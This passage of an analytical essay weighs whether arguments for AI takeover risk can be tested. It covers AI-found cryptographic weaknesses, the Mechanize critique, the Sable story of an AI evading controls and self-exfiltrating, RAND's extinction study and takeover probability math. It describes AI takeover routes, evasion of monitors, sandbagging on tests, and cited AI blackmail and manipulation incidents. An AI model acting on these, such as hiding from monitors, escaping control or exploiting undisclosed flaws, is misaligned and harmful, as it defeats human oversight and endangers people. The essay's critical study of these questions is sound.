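The HAWK attack harmed nobody because nobody was using HAWK. A discovery later in the year was closer to the kind the risk argument is about. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there all along. The companies told the US government before the announcement and are withholding their methods.

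Officials confirmed the discovery without describing it. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it "new" and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but on the same day the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move quickly to newer encryption. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common encryption methods (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

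Nobody outside a small circle knows how serious the weaknesses are. They might break the affected standards completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Experts consulted by Geller had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

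Even so, this supports the first two claims better than anything from 1933 does. For decades, cryptographers expected the main threat to these methods to come from quantum computers, but no quantum computer can break them yet. Meanwhile, AI found a different threat in mathematics that people had studied for years.

NIST designed its new standards to resist quantum computers, but they also help against the unexpected danger. They rest on different mathematics and, according to the joint statement, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. It is partly luck that the new standards help. Anthropic had published theoretical weaknesses in two of the newer algorithms that same week, though Johnson reports that they are not serious enough for anyone to abandon either algorithm. The switch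 also comes too late for some secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them one day.

The evidence on the third claim is suggestive. Two of the strongest AI developers made the discovery, as one would expect if such discoveries go to the most capable groups. But they made it independently and within months of each other, so neither had it to itself. A discovery that several groups are close to making is unlikely to give any of them a lasting lead, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 showed that a lead can be short even when the leader tries to keep its methods secret.

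Neither the HAWK attack nor the December discovery gave anyone decisive power. That counts against the idea that every unforeseen discovery does so, but it is weaker evidence about what an enemy could have done with the December discovery, because both companies reported what they found and did not try to exploit it. If the weaknesses do allow someone to forge signatures or read private messages, an AI that found them first and kept quiet could have used them to get into some computers until someone else made the same discovery. It would then have needed to turn that access into control of things that do not depend on encryption, such as staffed power stations.

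## Whether the risk claims can be tested

The surprises of 2026 fit the risk argument, but they support it only if rival theories gave less reason to expect them. Critics complain that the risk argument describes what a superintelligence would do to people but hardly anything they should expect to see beforehand. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which Mechanize published in November 2025, makes this complaint at length. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote it, run Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI systems meant to do people's jobs. They open by noting that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the dispute, though this doesn't make their argument better or worse.

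### The coworker's cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods give AI systems alien preferences, which will be deadly once the systems are powerful enough. Mechanize's three founders call this theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. They ask that it also predict something about weaker systems, not that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence.

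Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems. Their online supplement lists six kinds of misbehavior, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude, antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok (which called itself "MechaHitler"), and chatbots that drove users into delusions. They say a theory of alien drives predicts such behavior. Mechanize answers that these are human failings, since Hitler was human. It also argues that they are rare, because millions of people use chatbots every day and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill everyone.

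Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to this good behavior because developers train chatbots to sound friendly, and many different goals could produce that result. Mechanize replies that one could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second explanation seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

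But the poisoning theory is silly because poisoners are rare, not because it can't be tested. A laboratory could test the cookies. Suppose one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, and a poisoner is a hundred times as likely as anyone else to bring cookies. A coworker who brings cookies still has only about a one in 100,000 chance of being a poisoner. We know from long experience that poisoners are rare, but nobody has comparable experience of what motives far more capable machines would have. The example helps Mechanize only if dangerous motives are also rare in AI, which is what the two sides disagree about.

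The founders also compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology. They say the two build theories about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, support them with long chains of abstract reasoning, and explain their concepts through parables. They say the conclusion is an end of days in which humanity achieves alignment or dies, with no room for muddling through. The founders don't call every wrong belief theological. They exclude belief in a flat Earth because it starts from observations, however badly people interpret them.

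A resemblance to theology is not evidence that a claim is false. People who planned for nuclear war also reasoned at length about an event that nobody had seen and nobody wanted to test. The founders' stronger objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave well, and later maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both.

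### Motives and power

Nearly all of this concerns what AI systems would want. Mechanize concedes a great deal about what they could do. The founders write that genetic engineering, continued for many generations, would produce people "who could defeat all the unenhanced humans easily". They describe a continuum from powerless agents to agents that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily switch it off but it can't conquer anyone. So they accept something close to the power premise, at least for the most powerful agents on that continuum.

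The founders reject the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares see between AI too weak to kill everyone, when people can still correct their mistakes, and AI strong enough that a single failure is final and every safety measure has to work the first time. They expect a long intermediate period instead, in which developers notice problems and fix them, as engineers did with cars and planes. They point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

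Gradual growth in ability can still end in sudden disaster, just as water rising a centimeter a day behind a dam can eventually flood the valley in an afternoon. But gradual growth can be measured along the way, so the power premise is easier to test if Mechanize is right about the continuum. Those measurements would not show how large a lead in ability would be enough to take control.

LessWrong user S.K. reposted the essay with objections between the paragraphs. S.K. argues that we can learn little from the absence of AI plots, because no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so an AI that tried would gain nothing. The objections also include the claim that leading models can probably detect when someone is testing them. To show how gradual correction could fail, S.K. cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which researchers miss the first badly misaligned system because they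 can't read its reasoning. A scenario can show that such a failure is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

S.K. also disputes that all of the misbehavior comes from human drives. GPT-4o kept bringing up spirals and got users to post about them on Reddit, something few people would want to do. S.K. adds that AI systems with only human drives would still not be reassuring, since human drives were enough to produce the Nazis.

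One reader of Mechanize's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called alien preferences a red herring, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish aims would be dangerous too. If that is right, the power premise matters more, because ordinary motives are common and the risk depends on whether the system could win.

Another reader argued that many risk arguments are logical and don't need experiments. If a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry even if no current model could do it. This is true, but the same reasoning can't show how likely the deception is to succeed.

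### A burning room and an asteroid

In 2023, the pseudonymous critic 1a3orn made a similar charge in the comments on the LessWrong post *OpenAI could help x risk by wagering itself*, and Daniel Kokotajlo answered it there. 1a3orn argued that anyone who understands intelligence well enough to be 99 percent sure of doom should be able to make other surprising predictions about AI. If someone warned of an asteroid strike, we would want to know where to look for the asteroid before moving into bunkers.

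Kokotajlo replied that falsifiability is symmetric, using the well-known cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. A pessimist who says the fire will kill the dog also predicts that the room will get hotter and brighter. That prediction can test the pessimist's view against the view that the fire will go out. It can't test it against the view of an optimist who agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive, because both people expect the same observations until the very end. Their views are equally untestable against each other, so neither can reject the other's view for that reason.

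No number of years without a takeover would refute the claim that AI will someday take control, but a single takeover would refute the claim that it never will. Similarly, an afternoon without seeing a leopard doesn't refute the claim that there is one in the forest, though one sighting would settle the question. People who predict a takeover can make their claim falsifiable by adding a date or a level of ability. Stating probabilities also helps, because observations can then count against a claim without refuting it, just as each afternoon without a sighting makes it a little less likely that the forest has a leopard.

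Kokotajlo argues that when two theories fit everything people have seen, we can still compare their assumptions, their simplicity and the arguments for them. This shows that a claim isn't false just because it is untestable, but it doesn't support being 99 percent sure of doom. Someone that sure has to get all of their certainty from such comparisons, and informed people who make them reach very different conclusions.

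He also disputed the claim that the pessimists had made no predictions. About ten years earlier, he said, they had predicted that human-level AI would arrive within their lifetimes, that it would be one general agent instead of a collection of tools, and that companies and nations would race to build it at the expense of safety. Another commenter answered that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had forecast much of this in the 1990s. 1a3orn added that Yudkowsky had expected AI to come from clever algorithms more than from computing power. Kokotajlo thought this was uncharitable because, as he recalled, better algorithms account for about half of recent progress.

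A correct prediction supports a theory less when people who reject the theory made the same prediction. One of Mechanize's readers gives an example from 1998, when researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it circled near its starting point and kept collecting the reward. When a model cheats on a coding task today, that fits Yudkowsky's theory, but researchers already knew before MIRI existed that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards.

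### How an observation changes the odds

Probability theory gives an exact rule for how much an observation favors one theory over another:

odds afterward = odds before × (probability of the observation under theory A / probability of it under theory B).

Suppose someone gives the power premise a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. If an observation has a probability of 0.9 whether the premise is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Polite chatbots are such an observation if both sides expect developers to succeed in training them to be polite.

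If the observation has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, the odds of A triple to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise that probability to 50 percent.

An observation can raise the probability of a theory only if its absence would have lowered it. Here the probability that the observation does not occur is 0.1 under theory A and 0.7 under theory B. If it does not occur, the odds of A against B fall to a seventh of what they were, and a 10 percent probability for A drops below 2 percent. So if Yudkowsky and Soares count Grok's outbursts as evidence for alien drives, they should accept that a year without outbursts would be evidence against such drives. Likewise, critics who are reassured by friendly chatbots must become more worried when chatbots turn nasty.

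The arithmetic is easy, but the 0.9 and the 0.3 need a source. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that estimates of "P(doom)", the chance that AI wipes out humanity, have none. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children died before they were six, and anyone could check his calculation. AI researchers' estimates of P(doom) range from 0 to 99 percent, and there are no records to check them against.

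Cosmos Institute distinguishes "proximate" estimates, such as how often a model deceives people under given conditions, from the "ultimate" estimate of extinction. Researchers can test proximate estimates, but nobody has a tested model for getting from them to the ultimate one. During the covid pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists fed hospital data into models and compared the results with actual deaths. Cosmos Institute also asks what outcome could show that a P(doom) of 30 percent was wrong, since that estimate already allows a 70 percent chance that humanity survives.

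That last complaint would also apply to asteroids, where it is wrong. In February 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3 percent. Within days, new measurements of its path reduced the chance almost to zero, so nobody had to wait until 2032 to learn that the first figure was too high. But the astronomers could connect their measurements to a collision using laws of motion tested on thousands of other orbits. Nobody has similarly tested laws for AI. The probabilities that go into the rule are therefore personal judgments, though both sides can at least write theirs down before they see the result.

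### Contests that could count either way

The power premise implies that enough ability can make up for a lack of resources, even against opposition. Researchers could test this in contests between unequal sides. They could build a sealed copy of a company's computer network, give an AI a small budget and limited access, and have skilled defenders try to keep it from reaching a target. Then they could increase the defenders' budget until the AI won only half the time. Kaufman's break-even games against weaker chess players measured the value of a knight in much the same way.

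A single model's break-even point would be little evidence by itself, so the contest would need to be repeated with each new model. The premise would gain support if the first model broke even against defenders with twice its budget, the second against defenders with four times its budget, and the third against defenders with eight times. It would lose support if all three broke even at about twice their own budget while their scores on other tests kept rising.

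Several other measurements would bear on the premise long before any catastrophe.

| What people could measure | Result that favors the power premise | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contests at unequal resources | Each new model overcomes a larger disadvantage | The disadvantage stays the same as test scores rise |
| Hiding from a fixed set of monitors | More capable models get caught less often | Monitors catch them as often as before |
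| Trading or running a business from a small, equal start | More capable agents end up with a much larger share | Shares barely differ once many capable agents compete |
| Forecasting events that depend on people | AI pulls far ahead of the best humans | AI levels off near the best humans |

AI forecasting has already been tested against people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI bots with ten professional forecasters from the prediction site Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026, the ten best bots trailed by 0.26 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such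 as who will win an election.

Human-level forecasting by AI doesn't yet favor either side, because someone who thinks human affairs are mostly unpredictable would expect AI to catch up with the best forecasters and then stop improving. The power premise would gain support if AI went well beyond them, particularly on questions about the effects of possible actions. Alexander lists these conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An AI planning a conflict would depend heavily on answering them well, since it would have to judge the results of moves before making them.

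In all these tests, a model might do badly on purpose if S.K. is right that models can tell when someone is testing them, so a failure would be weaker evidence than a success. A success would also need careful interpretation, because breaking into a sealed network falls far short of controlling a country, and people who doubt the power premise may also expect AI to be good at hacking. If they gave that result a probability of 0.6 and defenders of the premise gave it 0.9, it would multiply the odds of the premise by only 1.5.

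Both sides would have to agree in advance on thresholds for any of these tests. *OpenAI could help x risk by wagering itself* proposes that an AI company stake its reputation on a public claim about its ability to control its systems, worded so that nobody could deny a failure. For instance, a company might promise that none of its models will get past its monitors during a year of staged attacks by outside experts. A failure would give the public a clear warning, while a success would be real evidence against the need for extreme measures. According to the post, any company would be unlikely to agree because it would have nothing to gain.

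### Eighteen months of forecasts

People have already tested the claim that AI abilities would grow quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

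Todd's forecasts were better than most but still too slow. In an essay published in March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many people accused the essay of repeating the hype of company leaders. Todd mainly claimed that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: larger initial training runs, further training by reward, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets a model work as an agent. All four have kept working so far, but AI improved faster than Todd estimated it would by the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

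The scorecard is good evidence against the view that AI would stall, and a reason to distrust forecasts that it will stay weak. It also shows that a superforecaster's record on elections may not carry over to AI, as Cosmos Institute warned. But one unexpectedly fast period could have caused most of the errors, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The scorecard also does little to support the power premise. Narayanan and Kapoor, too, expect AI to become far more capable, but they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what happens next. Rapid progress was likely under both theories, so observing it barely changes the odds between them.

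## How much detail a risk argument owes

Todd could score forecasts of AI progress because they came with dates and numbers. Accounts of how a superintelligence would defeat humanity rarely have either, so skeptics ask what the machine would do first and what it would do next. A defender who says only that it would find a way gives them nothing to check. If the defender instead describes a specific series of events, the skeptics reply that such a specific series is unlikely, and that people can block it now that they have heard about it.

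Each answer is reasonable, but no warning can satisfy a critic who uses both. A consultant might tell a bank manager that thieves could get into the vault. The manager asks how, and rejects "they would find a way" as too vague. So the consultant describes a thief who bribes the night guard and copies a key. The manager moves the key to a safer place and considers the problem solved. The bank is now safe from that thief, but the manager has learned almost nothing about how many other ways in there are.

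### Five steps and five routes

Adding an event to a story never makes the story more likely and usually makes it less likely, because the chance that two things both happen is never higher than the chance of either one. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and an AI has an independent 0.8 chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

Adding detail to a prediction cannot make it more probable, but people often judge the detailed version more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although relations are suspended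 in every case where both things happen. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

The chance of a takeover also depends on how many routes lead to one. If there are five independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. A critic could therefore be right that each route is unlikely to succeed without having shown that the overall risk is low.

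Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful. An AI that gets past one set of guards is probably more capable than they thought, so it has a better chance against the next set. If its chance is 0.8 at the first step and 0.95 at each later one, it completes all five with probability 0.65. But the first theft may put everyone on alert. If the chances fall from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of completing all five steps is only 0.07. Routes can also share a weakness, as when all five depend on deceiving the same supervisors.

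Someone who knows only the separate chance of each step or route can say surprisingly little about the total.

| | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five necessary steps, 0.8 each | 0.33 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Five sufficient routes, 0.1 each | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose there are five routes, each with a 0.1 chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 0.1 if they all succeed or fail together, and 0.5 if no two can succeed together. So a critic who multiplies the probabilities of many steps to get a tiny number has to explain how the steps affect one another, and a defender who argues that one of many routes is bound to work has to do the same for the routes.

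### The world around Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of their book on the story of an AI called Sable, which Kraus describes as a way to make the threat more concrete. Sable evades its safety controls, steals a copy of itself and runs the copy unmonitored. It gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a true superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's choice of strategy is hard to predict, so they cannot be offering the story as a step-by-step forecast.

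Kraus objects that the obstacles in the story show people where they could stop a real Sable. For instance, Sable starts to think in a language its makers cannot interpret well, which a more cautious company would treat as a warning.

Kraus also complains that the rest of the world barely reacts. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and hundreds of companies adopt it just as carelessly. No government has meaningful rules on AI. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's advanced cyberattacks and blame human hackers every time. The plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects that an AI started it. Kraus finds this hard to believe, since a world with AI as capable as Sable would probably already have been through job losses, scams and public alarm.

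Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to judge how much such faults matter. They imagine that events had gone slightly differently and ask whether a model of history would still hold. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next great technological revolution from the dates of earlier ones, does badly on this test because the industrial revolution could have come later if Europe had had less coal. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, does better because it is hard to think of a plausible change that would have broken it while modern civilization survived.

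A reader could treat Sable's story the same way and ask whether Sable still wins if the agencies suspect an AI after a month, or if the company has better security. If Sable wins in most versions, showing that one step would fail does little to weaken the argument. If it wins only when every company and government is careless, the story is mainly a prediction about companies and governments, and is best checked by people who study them.

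Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say that if Sable were blocked, it would try something else. That may be true, but it limits how much the story supports their case. If learning that every step would be blocked would not lower their confidence that humanity would lose, then hearing the story should not raise anyone else's. The story can still show that the parts of a takeover could fit together, which some readers may have doubted.

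### A best guess about 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues call the scenario *AI 2027* their "best guess" at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. They based it on trends, expert feedback and more than a dozen tabletop exercises (role-playing games used to rehearse a crisis) with hundreds of participants. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. A concrete scenario lets readers say which parts they think would not happen.

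A best guess in this sense can be very unlikely. Suppose a scenario makes 20 independent predictions, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is about 1 percent, even though every other combination of right and wrong predictions is less likely. On average, four will be wrong. The writers should therefore expect some mistakes, and a critic who finds one has to show that the outcome depends on it.

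Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), introducing a podcast about the scenario, acknowledge that some reviewers praised its creativity and others questioned its methods. One reason for doubt is that the players in the exercises decide what happens. Playing through a crisis is a good way to discover what somebody forgot, but a hundred games in which AI takes over may show only that the players expected it to. Another reason is the style. Alexander rewrote the scenario to make it engaging, and Kokotajlo and colleagues joke that "the fun parts of the story are his". Good writing brings an argument more readers, but it can also make a sequence of events feel more probable than it is, as the invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

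Still, the detail has been useful in the way Lifland hoped. The scenario specified both that medicine cures aging and that people remain helpless against disease, so Buterin could object that the two are inconsistent. He could not have made that objection to the bare claim that a superintelligence would win.

### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

In a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, tried to check particular ways AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician was skeptical of the danger. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

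RAND researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to. They did not count catastrophes that left survivors. For each of three familiar dangers, they compared what killing everyone would require with the obstacles to doing it. Excerpts from their report appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | RAND's finding |
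|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, or to rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would help cause it |

Extinction would be difficult to cause because Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and an AI would then have to find isolated communities that were hiding from the disease. The report adds that an attacker might combine methods, so that no single method would have to kill everybody.

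Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as factories
- the ability to get people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone

This list is more useful than the verdicts on individual routes, because people can use it to see what to deny an AI whichever route the AI tries.

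The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It asked why an advanced AI should limit itself to the three methods RAND thought of. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people and then kill the rest whenever it liked. As an example, it cited the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's population.

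The general point is right, and it matters here because the power premise is about control, not extinction. An AI that kept people alive would not need RAND's fourth requirement, since people could go on maintaining its power stations. But the example is misleading, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their country and was threatening to bomb another city. An AI would need an equivalent of that army, and the reply does not specify one. Its suggestions, that the AI might manipulate public opinion or hire people with stolen money, are by its own account speculation that no calculation could settle.

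A reader asked whether the first step wouldn't be to describe a strategy that RAND had missed. The exchange ended in the usual dilemma, because RAND had checked only some of the possible routes and its critics were appealing to others that nobody can check. Even so, three skeptics who set out to show that no scenario worked ended up describing the third scenario as a possible falsification of their hypothesis, which is further than they would have got by debating whether superintelligence is magic.

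### Two carbon atoms

The idea of microscopic factories is older than Sable's story. Yudkowsky has described an AI that builds tiny machines out of a diamond-like material. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at once. He called this a "lower bound" scenario, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least that well. A lower bound claims more than an illustration does, because the scenario can set one only if the machines could be built.

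The blogger titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated whether anyone could. titotal is a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, but does not claim expertise in this kind of machine. titotal reviewed the published work of a group that had tried to build a "nanofactory", a device that would assemble objects atom by atom, including copies of itself. The group began in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. titotal also questioned Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who led the project's only experimental team.

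The group's first task was to pick up a pair of carbon atoms with a fine tip and leave them on a diamond surface. The tip can't grip by friction at that scale, so it has to bond to the atoms and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and ripping it away. In one of the group's simulations, the better of two tips failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five. In a later simulation, that tip always worked, but titotal doubted the result. Two tips could also stick together if they touched, which would make them useless.

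Moriarty's team never got as far as trying it. After ten months they had only a few blurred images of the diamond surface, and without good images nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. They moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

titotal concludes that such factories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. titotal stresses that failed research is not bad research, and that nobody has shown the machines to be impossible. Other approaches, such as folding strands of DNA into useful shapes, have made real progress.

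The obvious reply is that a superintelligence would work faster than the current rate. In the discussion under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one reader asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. The reader guessed about a 50 percent chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5 percent chance that it would use the diamond-like material. titotal thought that experiments would be the bottleneck. An AI that relied on people in a laboratory would have to work at their pace, and one that wanted a laboratory without people would first need people to build it. The reader answered that machines with an obedient nation of helpers might build one in a year or two. Both admitted that they were guessing.

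Part of titotal's case is out of date. In 2023, titotal used AI at work mainly to speed up some coding and help with bureaucratic applications. AI can now do far more of the theoretical work, though that does not help anyone prepare a clean diamond surface. The investigation is still good evidence against treating this machine as the least a superintelligence could do, but it is weak evidence about machines made of other materials.

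Another commenter had started writing "covalently bonded" instead of "diamondoid", because the old word made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond structures atom by atom. titotal objected that covalent bonds hold together all existing bacteria, so the new phrase gave readers nothing to look up. A physicist could use the old word to find the relevant experiments and see how they had gone, so replacing it made the claim harder to check without making it more likely to be true.

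### Stories that are risky to tell

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen says he believes that superintelligence could end civilization but does not expect a scenario to convince anyone. He works through one to show why. In it, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to help make and release a deadly virus. A skeptic says the system would refuse, and Nielsen answers that somebody will build or alter a system to comply. When the skeptic doubts that anyone wants to end the world, Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, whose leaders tried to start an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons.

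Nielsen thinks the skeptic's best reply is that police, laboratories and governments would respond as they have to earlier dangers. He grants that such responses usually work but thinks a danger might grow too quickly for them. The two could continue for many more rounds, and neither would have to give in, because each answer makes the scenario a little more plausible but doesn't show how plausible it is.

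Nielsen concludes that people disagree because they need different amounts of evidence before they worry, and because some are more comfortable than others with simplified models. He compares the dispute to early climate research. In the early twentieth century, the leading scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks arguments about superintelligence are still at the earlier stage, with the added problem that a superintelligence might do something we could not predict. He criticizes both writers who confuse a plausible story with a fact and skeptics who look for small flaws in a scenario so they can dismiss it.

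Nielsen's earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), gives three reasons why it is hard to make a good argument for the danger. The best evidence that somebody could destroy the world would be working instructions, and publishing those would create the danger. A convincing warning may also lead people to prevent the disaster, so the warning never comes true. And if a human can describe a route to extinction in detail, Nielsen says, that route does not require superhuman intelligence.

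However, people can describe things they cannot do. Anyone can describe winning the trust of ten thousand strangers in a week or breaking into a hundred guarded networks on the same night, and an AI might be the first to do either. A defender of a risk argument can therefore describe a route they lack the skill to follow, as long as they specify which skill they lack and how much of it the AI would need.

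A detailed risk argument can give readers instructions for causing harm. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor once told a writer that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. That remark was published in a book and prompted at least two people to work out their own designs. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, removed a section on dangerous viruses from the published version of a talk, although everything in it was already public. He expected critics to call the talk too vague without the section and irresponsible with it, but decided it was better to leave it out.

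But someone with no details to give could also say that sharing them would be dangerous. The solution is to show the details to a few people who are able to judge them and have no reason to exaggerate. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. They told the US government first and kept their methods from the public, yet Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, could confirm that the discovery was valid. A researcher who believes there is an easy route to catastrophe could ask for the same kind of confirmation, and readers could reasonably give little weight to a secret that no independent expert has seen.

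### What each use of a claim requires

The dilemma is easier to escape once we ask what a scenario is for. A story too speculative to support a probability estimate may still be enough to show that something is possible.

| Claim | What the person making it owes |
|---|---|
| This could happen. | A mechanism whose steps fit together |
| This has a certain probability. | The assumptions behind the number, and a class of similar cases |
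| Governments should take costly action against it. | Both of these, and the signs that would change the advocate's mind |

Physicists tested a claim of possibility this way in 1946, when they investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. Because the claim included a mechanism, they could calculate whether it would work, and they concluded that it would not. The calculation was worth doing without an estimate of how probable the disaster was. By this standard, Sable's story can be unlikely as long as it is coherent, and a critic has to show that one of its steps could not work.

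Estimating the probability of a disaster takes more detail than showing that it is possible, because many possible things never happen. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people who reason from similar cases seldom explain why they grouped those cases together, though the grouping can decide the answer. As a young man, Nielsen feared overpopulation and acid rain, and neither turned out as badly as he expected. The risk from AI looks small if AI belongs with feared disasters of that kind, and large if it belongs with meetings between peoples of very unequal technology. A forecaster who says 20 percent should say which comparison produced the number, and what the number would be under the other one. Spelling out the assumptions will usually make the forecast less certain, since it doesn't cover futures in which they are false.

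Risk arguments need the most detail when they are used to support drastic policies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from MIRI, says that the default course of AI development carries an unacceptably high likelihood of human extinction, and calls on the United States to build the capability to halt dangerous AI work. Yudkowsky and Soares go further. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, they would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and would have an international coalition destroy illegal data centers, by airstrike if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war.

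How strong the case has to be depends on the price. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *r* the share of that probability a policy would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happened and *C* the cost of the policy, including any new dangers it creates. The policy is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a worldwide halt would cost 2 percent as much as the catastrophe and halve its probability. The halt would be worthwhile if that probability were above 4 percent. A rule requiring laboratories to guard their AI models better might cost 0.01 percent as much as the catastrophe and cut its probability by a tenth, so it would be worthwhile above 0.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a scenario can be detailed enough to justify the security rule and still far too sketchy to justify enforcing a halt with airstrikes. An adviser who expected the airstrikes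 to start a war would have to add the cost of the war to *C*.

Advocates of a halt should also say what would lead them to end it. They could agree to relax the rules if each new model did no better than the last against well-equipped defenders in contests of the kind already described. Without a commitment like this, a government cannot tell a temporary precaution from a permanent ban. Opponents who say they would support a halt "if the evidence were strong enough" should likewise say what evidence would be enough.

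### Confident denials

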